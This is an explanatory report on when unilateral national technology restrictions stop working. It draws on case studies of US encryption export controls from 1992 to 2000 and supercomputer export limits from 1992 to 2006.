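# When Unilateral National Restrictions on a Technology Stop Working

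## What a unilateral restriction is and how to tell when it has stopped working

Governments sometimes restrict a technology without waiting for other countries to do the same. Until June 2000, for example, an American company needed a licence to export a standard commercial PC to many countries. *The Wall Still Stands!* (2003), by the trade lawyer Christopher Corr, cites this as a control that had fallen behind the technology, since such machines were by then generic and freely available. The requirement had presumably stopped working at some earlier point, when it no longer kept computers from anybody who wanted one.

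A *unilateral restriction* is a ban, licence requirement or funding limit that one country imposes on a technology without matching action by other countries. The European Union counts as one country when it acts as a bloc. A restriction is *effective* while it achieves its stated aim, whether at home or abroad. It is *politically feasible* while it can survive pressure from courts, legislatures, industry and trading partners. Its *window* is the period when it is both effective and politically feasible.

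A restriction works if it achieves its stated aim, even if critics think that aim is the wrong one. A rule meant to keep a procedure out of a country's own clinics is effective if those clinics stop performing it, regardless of what happens in other countries.

### Workable rules and wanted rules

Effectiveness and political feasibility often come apart. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, placed five technologies on a chart with two axes: whether the United States could make a policy of denial work, and whether enough of the people concerned would want it. (They use "feasible" for the first, so their "feasible" is close to "effective" as defined above.)

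Controls on quantum computing, quantum sensing and advanced navigation technology could have held for a time, because the United States was ahead, access to key materials was limited and the research was young. But no danger was clear enough to outweigh the gains from private development. Americans broadly agreed on keeping computer vision, the software that interprets images, from repressive governments, but it had already spread too widely for controls to work, and too much of it was intangible. Among the technologies assessed, controls were both workable and desirable only for hypersonic weapons, and only if the aim was to limit the number of countries that had them. They would have come too late to hold back Russia and China.

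Gallagher and colleagues call these placements subjective, and others might place the dots differently. The hypersonic case still shows that the same control on the same technology can work for one purpose and be useless for another.

A rule that works but is too burdensome tends to fall to pressure from the people it burdens. A popular but useless rule can last much longer, because it may burden its opponents too little for them to fight it.

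### Four kinds of restriction

What a restriction has to stop goes a long way to deciding how it can fail.

An export control forbids sending a good, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The government has authority over its own exporters but none in the country whose access it wants to limit. The control fails if that country buys an equivalent elsewhere, smuggles in the original or learns to make its own. The American rules on encryption, supercomputers and AI chips are all export controls.

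A government that bans imports controls both the border and the domestic market, so a rival supplier abroad does not weaken the ban. The dangers are smuggling and pressure over trade. Foreign exporters complain to their governments, and domestic buyers who depend on the foreign product complain to theirs. Mexico's decree on genetically modified corn drew objections from both groups.

Bans on a domestic activity, such as growing a crop, trading a cryptocurrency or cloning a human being, must be enforced against people already in the country, possibly many of them. These people can continue in secret or go somewhere the activity is legal. For these bans, enforcement matters more than foreign supply, and it is easier when the activity requires a large building than when it requires only a telephone.

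Research is the hardest to contain because scientists publish, so one laboratory abroad can supply everyone with the result. A funding limit is even weaker than a ban on the research, since it removes only one source of money and other funders can step in. But if the aim is only to keep taxpayers from paying for work that many of them find objectionable, the limit achieves it on the day it takes effect, regardless of research elsewhere. Much of the argument over American stem cell policy is about whether the real aim is to prevent the research or only to keep taxpayers from paying for it.

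### Foreign availability, CoCom and Wassenaar

*Foreign availability* is the supply of a comparable product from countries that do not restrict it. American law has long treated it as a reason to lift an export control. In 1977 the U.S. Congress exempted goods from export controls if foreigners could get them elsewhere in significant quantities and comparable quality, unless the president found that lifting the control would harm national security.

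The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export licensing, sets out the current test in its *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. The item must be available in fact to the country concerned, come from a non-American source, be of comparable quality, and be available in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. For a country such as China or Russia, that means enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would add little to its military potential. The test covers only national security controls and excludes the encryption products that the government moved off its munitions list in 1996.

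The obvious remedy for foreign availability is to persuade the other suppliers to adopt the same restriction. According to the consultancy International Business-Government Counsellors, American officials recognised after the Second World War that controls would not work if other countries freely sold the same goods. In 1949 the United States and its allies formed CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from communist countries. It had 17 members by the end and worked by consensus, which in practice gave each member a veto over the others' exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006). A restriction that several supplier countries apply under an agreement like this is called a *multilateral control*. Restricted goods still get through these controls.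 In 1987 it came out that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviet navy milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers.

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 33 founding members in 1996, including Russia, according to its own history. Members cannot veto one another's exports, so each decides for itself what to export and may sell a customer what another member has just refused. American negotiators proposed a rule against such undercutting in December 1999, but Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked it.

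An American export control since 1994 can be unilateral in practice even when the product is on a shared list. Corr cites a 2002 finding by the General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress, that American controls on chip-making equipment for China were ineffective. The United States was the only Wassenaar member that saw China's purchases as a cause for concern. Congress declared in the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* that multilateral controls are the "most effective" and that unilateral controls on widely available items "generally are less effective".

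### Supply chains, skilled people and foreign markets

Three factors might explain why some restrictions outlast others.

One place to look is the supply chain. A *chokepoint* is an input to production, such as a raw material, component or machine, with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the product. A country that controls a chokepoint can act alone, but its restriction starts to fail once another supplier appears outside its reach. The restriction can hasten this by guaranteeing the new supplier a market, and Gallagher and colleagues found that past American controls sometimes spurred the target to develop its own technology. Software usually has no chokepoint because copying it costs nothing, and Gallagher and colleagues expect attempts to deny access to a technology that is almost entirely software to fail.

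Skilled people are another, because much of the skill in making advanced things is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot fully write it down. Others need years to catch up if the few who have this skill stay put, but if those few leave, the restricted work can begin again wherever they settle. A ban on their work gives them a reason to go. Governments know this, and under American rules, as Corr explains, an engineer who goes through controlled technical data with a foreign colleague inside the United States may be making an export. But a count of departing scientists is weak evidence by itself. One also has to show that they did abroad what the rule had stopped them from doing at home.

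The last factor, market integration, mainly affects political feasibility. A company that earns much of its income abroad loses sales to foreign rivals when its own government restricts it, and it has the money and motive to lobby against the restriction. According to Corr, American business largely accepted export controls from the 1950s through the 1970s because the United States was so far ahead that a foreign competitor was unlikely to take the lost order. Such competitors existed in the 1980s, and by the end of the decade business was anxious for looser rules. Trading partners can also add pressure. Gallagher and colleagues conclude from this history that denial is "a stopgap solution at best", since stricter controls provoke more opposition at home, among allies and in the target country. If they are right, every unilateral restriction eventually stops working, and the only uncertainty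 is how long that takes.

### Where the restricted activity goes

*Displacement* is the restricted activity that reappears elsewhere, as a share of what the restriction removed. Suppose a country's laboratories run 100 experiments a year before a ban and 20 after it, so the ban has removed 80. If laboratories abroad now run 60 more than before, displacement appears to be 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. But if the field was growing and they would have added 20 of those experiments without the ban, only 40 moved, and displacement is 50 per cent. The second figure is the right one, but it is much harder to get because it requires estimating what would have happened without the ban. Whether 50 per cent counts as failure depends on the ban's aim. The ban has achieved most of its aim if it was meant only to end the experiments at home, but less than half if it was meant to end them everywhere.

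Scholars disagree about how much displacement to expect. According to the "race to the bottom" view, firms move to wherever the rules are laxest, and governments lower their standards, or delay raising them, to keep firms. Most of this literature concerns pollution, where the prediction has matched the evidence poorly. The legal scholar Anu Bradford observes in *Exporting Standards* (2014) that businesses have not moved to pollution havens in large numbers. One explanation is that environmental rules add too little to a firm's costs to justify a move. But a technology ban takes away the whole business, so firms have a stronger incentive to leave.

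David Vogel's book *Trading Up* (1995) argued the opposite. California is a large market with strict limits on car exhaust. Manufacturers must meet these limits to sell there, and it is often cheaper to build one version of a car than two. Those that already comply then have a reason to lobby for the same limits elsewhere, where the rule would burden their competitors. Vogel called this the "California effect". *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) applied the idea to the European Union. Companies often follow EU rules worldwide on matters such as chemicals and privacy.

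Bradford's conditions are demanding. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. It must regulate something that cannot move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Companies must also find it impractical or unprofitable to keep different standards for different markets.

The statistical evidence is mixed. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found that developing countries which export cars and parts to places with stricter emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, used a broader measure, industry's spending on reducing pollution in each American state from 1977 to 1994, and found "at best a minor role for California". The effect seems real for some traded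 products but doubtful as a general rule. For technology restrictions, it should help a large importer that sets conditions on what it buys, but it offers little to a country that restricts its own exports and less to one that restricts research, since researchers and their funding can move.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, questions a different assumption, that if a useful technology can be built, somebody will build it. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog, collects counterexamples. Japan's shoguns kept up a ban on firearms for 250 years. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Maas thinks people underestimate such restraint because an unbuilt technology leaves few traces, and because later observers tend to assume an abandoned project could never have worked. The survey behind the essay contains "about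 160 candidate cases" by Maas's count, many of which still need much more analysis.

The list is a useful corrective, but much of it consists of states that gave up their own projects. A government that cancels its own nuclear-powered aircraft doesn't have to police private buyers. Maas also notes that past unilateral restraint was associated with long development that yielded no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, or public aversion, and that AI has less of all these. Most commercial technologies lack at least the first condition, because they yield profitable products during development.

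### Dating the end of a restriction

Four dates describe the course of a restriction. The first is the date the government imposed it. The *first substitute* is the first documented date on which users could get the restricted thing, or its equivalent, another way. The *first concession* is the date the government first loosened the rule. The last is the end of the rule, or its present state if it is still in force.

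Suppose a hypothetical rule begins in 2001 and works at first. A substitute appears in 2004, the government makes a concession in 2007, and it repeals the rule in 2010. The rule worked for at least three years and at most nine. How long exactly depends on how good and plentiful the substitute was and how much the concession loosened the rule. Some concessions loosen a rule very little. For example, a government that raises a technical threshold because all computers have become faster may just be keeping the restriction on the best machines. If the substitute had already been on sale in 2001, the rule might never have worked.

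Whether a restriction is still in force does not prove whether it works. A government may drop a rule because the rule has achieved its aim, or a new government may dislike it on principle. A court may also strike down a rule that is still working. Conversely, a rule can stay in force after it has stopped working. Under the American procedure, a president can keep a control in force after officials have formally found that foreign suppliers make it ineffective, provided the president also opens negotiations with those suppliers' governments.

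## US export controls on encryption, 1992 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War, nearly all its buyers were governments, and the United States put it on the Munitions List, the legal list of weapons and military equipment. Anyone who wanted to sell it abroad needed a licence from the State Department. The trade lawyers Altman and McGlone explain in their 1996 essay *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* that the State Department relied almost entirely on the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to decide which products needed a licence.

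The controls covered hardware, software and technical data, but no law limited the use of encryption inside the United States. An engineer who flew abroad with controlled software on a floppy disk had made an export. A licence application had to name the final customer, which a company selling through resellers often could not do, and approval could take months. The State Department could also refuse a licence for a product that foreigners could easily buy elsewhere, because the law on munitions did not require it to consider foreign availability.

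The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study that Congress had requested, gives two purposes for the controls: to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, and to let the government see and influence what American companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose access to much of foreign communications, so the controls were effective for as long as they slowed that loss, even if some foreigners already had good encryption.

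### Why the rules counted bits

An encryption key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one, and each added bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possibilities, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2^56, or 65,536 times as many. If the encryption method has no flaw that allows a shortcut, the key's length measures how hard the message is to read without the key, and officials can specify a key length in a rule.

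Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, compare this to sorting guns by calibre and leaving the small ones to civilians. It works less well for encryption, they point out, because a bank that moves a billion dollars needs protection as good as a general's. (Their history is the fullest account of the policy, but it is not a neutral one. Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, and both worked at Sun Microsystems, whose chief executive belonged to an industry group that wanted looser controls.)

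In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, found a 40-bit key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found one in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested 830,000 keys a second. It would have needed about 15 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key, though a thousand such machines could have tried every 56-bit key in under three years. Diffie and Landau say that a personal computer could already break a 40-bit key in about a month in 1992, which seems too fast given how many machines Doligez needed three years later.

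Forty bits was an odd limit for exportable encryption. It was too weak for companies whose secrets had to last more than a few weeks, and inconvenient for the NSA, whose equipment has a fraction of a second to screen each message for recording. Diffie and Landau argue that even 40-bit encryption would have seriously obstructed this screening if a few per cent of the world's traffic had used it. The National Research Council committee looked for an analysis behind the figure, found none, and supposed that it came from political bargaining.

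### From 40 bits to any length

The government had eased some of the paperwork since 1983, but it made its first general concession on the strength of exportable software in 1992. The NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, that products using either of two RSA methods with keys of up to 40 bits could be exported under the Commerce Department's lighter rules. These products often used public keys to exchange the secret ones. Public keys, which must be much longer to provide the same strength, were limited to 512 bits.

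By then a substitute was already in circulation. In June 1991, the American programmer Philip Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. He told a House subcommittee in October 1993 that it had spread around the world (*Testimony of Philip Zimmermann*, 1993). Federal prosecutors in San Jose investigated the export for about three years and dropped the case on 11 January 1996, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). They gave no reason, though The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* reports that one of them stressed that the law had not changed. MIT's publishing house had meanwhile printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government did not try to stop it.

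PGP counts as the first substitute, and foreigners had it by October 1993 at the latest. It was a poor substitute for most people because they had to find, install and learn a separate program. The NSA worried more about encryption built into ordinary software, which would protect people who never thought about encryption.

The Clinton administration tried to avoid the argument over key length by asking for access to encrypted messages instead. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which had 80-bit keys and left copies of them with federal agencies, but hardly anybody wanted it. In October 1996 the administration tried again with *key recovery*, a looser term for any system that lets the authorities obtain the key to a particular message. Companies could export products with key recovery whatever their key length. For two years from 1 January 1997, they could also export 56-bit products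 without key recovery if they committed to developing it.

An executive order of 15 November 1996 moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. It exempted these products from Commerce's usual test of whether comparable products were available abroad. President Clinton argued that debating the quality of foreign products in public would reveal classified information. The order also gave the Justice Department a vote on policy, so controls designed to support foreign intelligence gathering now also served domestic law enforcement.

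Exporters feared that no foreign customer would buy a product that the American government could open. Altman and McGlone asked whether a French company would accept such software, and whether an American company would accept software if the French government might hold the key. A coalition that included IBM, Apple and Hewlett-Packard still agreed to work on key recovery. In September 1998, before the two years were up, the administration dropped the condition. Any company could then export 56-bit products after one review, except to embargoed countries and those on the terrorism list. Insurers, hospitals, many online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies could receive products with longer keys.

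Part of that concession only made up for faster computers. Each doubling of computing speed removes one bit's worth of protection, so a fixed limit on key length becomes stricter over time, as does a fixed limit on exported computers. If speeds doubled every 18 months, users lost about 4 bits of protection in the six years after 1992. The government raised the limit by 16 bits, so it did loosen the restriction. But by then customers expected 128 bits, and longer keys cost them almost nothing extra.

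The administration also tried to get other supplier countries to adopt similar controls. Wassenaar members had been free to export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. In December 1998 they agreed to control mass-market products with keys above 64 bits and to remove controls on all products with keys up to 56 bits. The agreement formally made a mostly American restriction multilateral, but each government still decided for itself what to license, and some, such as Denmark's, had not restricted encryption before.

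On 16 September 1999, Vice President Al Gore announced that the United States would drop its limits on key length. After a technical review, companies could export encryption of any strength to non-government customers everywhere except seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Under the rules, which took effect on 14 January 2000, a company could ship its product thirty days after submitting it for review unless the government had objected. Companies could also export "retail" products, those on general sale that customers could not easily modify, to foreign governments.

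Equipment for large communications networks did not count as retail. Diffie and Landau call the rules a clever compromise because national networks were the main target of American interception. The government kept the part of the restriction it valued most while giving up the part that annoyed the most companies.

In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and to a group of close partners, including the United States. This put American companies at a disadvantage again, because they still had to wait thirty days. On 17 July the Clinton administration announced that they could ship immediately to any customer in the fifteen EU countries and eight others. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department's licensing agency, handled 1,094 encryption applications in fiscal year 2000, 37 per cent fewer than the year before, according to its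 *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). It approved 842, worth about $1.9 billion, refused nine, worth about $3 million, and returned the rest without a decision.

### What foreigners could buy

Industry's main argument throughout was that foreigners could get strong encryption anyway. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began keeping a list of encryption products in April 1993. In December 1997 the list included 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. A team from George Washington University and the company's successor updated the foreign part of the list in 1999. They posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, and searched trade magazines, buyers' guides and the web.

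Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries. The number from Germany had risen from 76 to 104, and the number from Japan from 6 to 18. At least 167 of the 805 products used one of five strong methods, most often Triple DES, which applies the 56-bit government standard three times, or IDEA, a Swiss design with a 128-bit key. The team judged foreign and American products similar in quality on average.

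Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for a security software company. The products are listed by name, so anyone can check the count. It does not measure sales or use, so a program with ten users counts as much as one with ten million. Some of the growth came from better searching. Five of Mexico's six products came from one company founded in 1996. Either the earlier survey missed that company or its products were not yet on sale.

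Quality was also hard to judge from a list of products. In 1996 Trusted Information Systems had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products themselves. When the National Research Council committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals, it found a British product that accepted a one-character key and an Israeli one that let users set the minimum key length to zero. The committee said it had no reason to think American products of this kind were better.

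The Commerce Department and the NSA had reached a less alarming conclusion in a joint study released in January 1996. American software still dominated the world market. The study found no general-purpose software with encryption from a foreign manufacturer, and every major producing country controlled its encryption exports to some extent. The agencies conceded that customers who could not test a product sometimes chose a foreign one because it was labeled as having stronger encryption. Both agencies ran the controls, so they had as much at stake as the industry did. Critics replied that the study ignored the advantage of being first, since American companies would struggle to win the market back once foreign ones had set the standard for secure software.

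These findings are compatible. In 1996 the foreign supply consisted mostly of separate security programs, while Americans sold the browsers, word processors and operating systems that most people used. Nobody knows how many foreigners would have used encryption if Netscape and Microsoft had been free to sell them the full version. The 1999 survey therefore could not show that the controls "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption abroad, as Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) say it did in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. For the same reason, the count cannot measure displacement.

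Single companies provide better evidence of displacement. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, sold software for internet banking. German banks could get only weak encryption in the exported Netscape and Microsoft browsers, because the US exemption for products made specially for banking did not cover general-purpose programs. Brokat offered them something stronger. By September 1998, it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking, according to a Commerce Department advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, but the restriction had helped the company enter a market where it then sold other things.

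Baltimore Technologies, with headquarters in London and Dublin, sold a program that sent the traffic of 40-bit export browsers through its own 128-bit encryption. American firms also found ways around the rules. RSA Data Security announced in 1996 that it would work with Chinese government scientists on new encryption software, which might be stronger than what it could freely export from the United States. A company could also sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner and let the partner add it. All this was apparently legal. The knowledge needed to write encryption software was in print, so nobody had to emigrate to use it, and the supply chain had no chokepoint.

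### Why the government gave way

Diffie and Landau put the internet first among the causes. It gave ordinary businesses a reason to want encryption and made software harder to stop at a border. Open-source software came next. The old rules were written for manufacturers who owned a finished product and could be held accountable, but volunteers in many countries were now writing programs together and publishing the source code. If an open-source operating system left the United States without encryption, foreign programmers could add it.

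These changes explain why the controls were in trouble by the late 1990s, and several events in 1999 help explain why the administration gave in when it did. In May the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Daniel Bernstein, who as a graduate student at Berkeley had wanted to publish the code of an encryption method online without a licence. The court held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, although a judge in Washington had decided a similar case the other way in 1996. The appeals court later withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the new export rules came first and the rehearing never took place.

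According to Diffie and Landau, the government was glad to avoid a Supreme Court ruling. But Bernstein's argument protected published source code and offered much less to companies selling finished products, which the 1999 announcement released for export.

Congress had a more direct interest in commercial exports. Members had introduced bills to loosen the controls since 1996, and in 1999 the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act came out of five House committees and was headed for a vote. The administration announced similar changes before the vote, which let it keep control of the rules. But the bill was a limited threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* shows that the Armed Services and Intelligence committees had rewritten it to be much more restrictive, and Diffie and Landau concede that no version was close to the votes needed to override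 a veto.

Europe was becoming less cooperative too. A report for the European Parliament in April 1999 described Echelon, a network through which the United States and its English-speaking allies intercepted commercial satellite traffic. Many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying to help its own companies, which it denied. Governments that had disagreed about encryption, from permissive Denmark to strict France, now all wanted more of it. This probably does more to explain the European decision of June 2000 and the failure of the Wassenaar deal than to explain the American policy change of September 1999.

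Support for the controls inside the government was also fading. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but they needed it to be secure, and they could not expect American companies to build strong encryption into products if that made them impossible to export. Intelligence agencies had lost some of their enthusiasm. Officials had defended the controls in public by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, so their proposals came to suit police with a court order more than an agency that wanted to sift everything. Gore, who was running for president, needed Silicon Valley's support.

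Of these, commercial pressure seems to have mattered most. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so the industry funded surveys and lobbied Congress year after year, and Gore had a reason to listen. But the evidence for this is mainly the order of events and the accounts of two authors from the industry that won.

### When the controls stopped working

By Diffie and Landau's account, the United States used export controls for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of encryption and "succeeded for forty of those years", or until around 1990. The National Research Council committee would have put the end of that success later. In 1996 it found that the controls were still slowing the use of encryption worldwide, because foreign companies had not filled the gap that American ones left. It also pointed out that Americans, who were free to use encryption,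 hardly used it either, so lack of interest explained some of the delay. The controls had never worked against the major powers, which made their own encryption.

The export controls did weaken encryption inside the United States, even though no law restricted it there. A company with half its customers abroad did not want to make, sell and support two versions of a product, and selling a stronger version at home would have made it obvious to foreign buyers that theirs was second-rate. So it often made one weak version for everybody. This is the California effect in reverse, since the laxer standard spread.

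Netscape made two versions of its browser. The version sold in US shops had 128-bit encryption, while the one on the internet, which foreigners could also download, had 40-bit. Most Americans downloaded the 40-bit version because it was easier. Microsoft planned to ship a version of the Windows NT operating system worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often would not. The FBI told the committee that export controls "may well have slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume" of encryption sales at home. Diffie and Landau believe that by the 1990s this domestic effect was at least as much the purpose of the controls as their effect abroad.

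If the controls were meant to delay mass-market encryption, they probably worked until at least 1996, several years after PGP had given determined users a way round them. They stopped being politically feasible in September 1999, and it is uncertain whether they were still achieving much by then. In 2001 the Bureau of Export Administration maintained that export controls on encryption "can be very effective", because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. But the bureau was assessing its own controls, as the law required, and by then they no longer stopped most of what those companies sold.

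### Export keys in 2015

Web browsers and websites encrypt their traffic with a protocol called SSL, later renamed TLS. In the 1990s, its designers added an export mode with short keys to comply with the export rules, and either side of a connection could request it. Adrian (2016) notes in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that TLS 1.0, published in 1999, still included this mode. US law soon stopped requiring short keys, but some software depended on the mode and many servers continued to accept it.

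On 3 March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw discovered by Karthikeyan Bhargavan of INRIA and colleagues. An attacker between a browser and a website can tell each that the other wants export mode. Bugs in many browsers let the attacker bypass the protocol's safeguards against this. The attacker then has to break a 512-bit public key. According to Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015), that took about seven hours and cost about $100 in rented computing.

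Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7 per cent of servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted export keys on the day of the announcement. The share soon fell to 6.5 per cent as operators switched off support for these keys. The NSA's public website had been among those at risk.

Logjam, which researchers published later the same year, was a flaw in the protocol, so even a browser without bugs was vulnerable. It affected Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key, in which both sides do arithmetic with a large shared prime number. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that after a week of computation on one 512-bit prime, the researchers needed only about a minute to break any connection that used it. That prime was used by 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers. Among the million most popular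 web addresses, 8.4 per cent of the sites that offered encryption were open to the attack. Threatpost, a security news site, counted three flaws of this kind within 364 days.

These figures count the sites an attacker could have reached and don't measure actual attacks. Export keys were supposed to be short enough for the NSA to break but too long for almost anybody else. After twenty years of faster computers and better algorithms, a university team could break them, and the makers of the main browsers responded to Logjam by refusing short keys.

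## US export limits on supercomputers, 1992 to 2006

The United States also limited exports of its fastest computers, again to keep foreign governments from using them for military work. A supercomputer, or high-performance computer, can help simulate a nuclear explosion, model airflow around a fighter plane or pick out a submarine by its sound. As with encryption keys, the rules relied on a numerical limit that faster technology soon made out of date. The case is unusually well documented because in 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments paid for a study of which computers the government could still control.

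### The agreement with Japan

Cray Research, an American company, began selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and Japanese companies could build them by the early 1980s. In 1984 the US and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate supercomputer exports to other countries. CoCom already restricted exports to the communist bloc, so the agreement mattered mainly for exports elsewhere.

Johnston (1998) judges in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that this system worked until the mid or late 1980s. The early machines were huge, there were few of them, and they needed long-term support from the manufacturer, so a buyer could hardly get one in secret and keep it running. American companies complained that Japan enforced the rules less strictly and let its manufacturers sell where American ones could not.

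The restriction was therefore never purely unilateral, but either government could loosen its own limit. In 1992 the American limit was 195 MTOPS, a measure of speed explained below. Makers of engineering workstations lobbied hard for relief during that year's election campaign, and by 1993 their ordinary machines had reached the limit. That autumn the Clinton administration raised the limit under the agreement to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan, which protested that the United States had acted alone, raised its own limit only to 1,500 (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006).

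In February 1994 the United States also came down to 1,500. Johnston attributes this to lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, though Japan's refusal to go higher may have helped.

### MTOPS and the country tiers

MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, measures how fast a computer's processors could calculate under ideal conditions. Real programs run more slowly because processors have to wait for memory and for each other. *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (General Accounting Office, 1998) reports that a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip scored 408 MTOPS in 1998. That was about twice the score that defined a supercomputer in 1992.

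In January 1996 the government replaced the single limit with four tiers of countries:

- Tier 1 had 28 countries, including Japan and most of Western Europe. They could buy any computer without a licence.
- Tier 2 had 106, including South Korea and most of Latin America. Exporters needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 had 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers and weapons programmes.
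- Tier 4 consisted of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, which could buy almost nothing.

The exporter, rather than the government, now decided whether a buyer in tier 3 was civilian. Later changes raised the limits as follows.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Buyers it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Most foreign buyers |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Most foreign buyers |
| January 1996 | 2,000 and 7,000 | Military and civilian buyers in tier 3 |
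| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |
| April 2006 | Replaced by a new measure | |

The civilian limit for tier 3 rose 27-fold in about six years, from 7,000 to 190,000, doubling about every 15 months. Chip performance doubled about every 18 months, by the rule of thumb known as Moore's law. A limit that rose at that rate would have reached about 112,000, so most of the increase only kept up with the technology.

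The pace was very uneven, however. The limit took three and a half years to rise from 7,000 to 12,300, while keeping up with improvements in chips would have meant raising it to about 35,000, so in practice the restriction became stricter. The limit then rose fifteenfold in under three years.

The 1992 limit of 195 cannot be used in the same calculation because it applied to most of the world, while the limit of 7,000 applied only to civilian buyers in the riskier countries. In 2000 the government stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers, so the limit for military buyers in tier 3 rose 95-fold between 1996 and 2002. Separate rules still let the government block the export of a computer of any speed to a nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programme.

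### How to decide what can be controlled

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, worked out a way to test whether a limit made sense, and Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, applied it again three years later. They argued that a control on computers rests on three premises:

- Some problems of great importance to national security need a high-performance computer, and without one nobody can solve them, or only badly.
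- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on such problems.
- High-performance computers have features that allow a government to control them.

Limiting a country's access to faster computers is pointless if they would not help it develop nuclear weapons. A country that has never tested a nuclear weapon lacks the data that a good simulation requires, and a faster computer does not supply it. The Department of Energy found in June 1998 that an emerging nuclear state could probably build only rudimentary weapons, for which a personal computer was adequate. China stood to gain most from faster machines, especially if a treaty banned testing. After testing weapons in May 1998, India and Pakistan could make better use than before of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second).

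In the 1995 study, a computer's controllability depended on its speed, size and entry-level price, the number sold, whether the manufacturer sold it directly or through resellers, and how easily the owner could upgrade it. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) shows how much these features varied. Cray had about 400 machines in use worldwide, all from a single source and hard to install, so it was fairly easy to know where each one was. IBM had sold nearly 100,000 of its RS/6000 workstations. The industry sold about 500,000 workstations a year, many through resellers, and users replaced them after a few years and resold the old ones.

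(One of the Russian co-authors of that paper headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory that wanted such computers. The paper proposed ways for Russia to earn access to them.)

Owners could also upgrade or combine slower computers to make a faster one. Some models had empty slots for extra processors, so a customer could buy a machine below the limit and upgrade it later without telling the manufacturer. Other customers could link many workstations into a cluster. By 1992 IBM was advertising that a cluster of its workstations had replaced a Cray at an American weapons laboratory.

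Linking computers into a cluster was difficult because the slowest part holds back the rest. Writing the software that divides the work among them was harder still, and Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on it for its own parallel computers. Goodman, Levin and colleagues therefore thought the source code was perhaps the easiest part of such a machine to control. The 1995 study did not recommend basing the limit on clusters alone.

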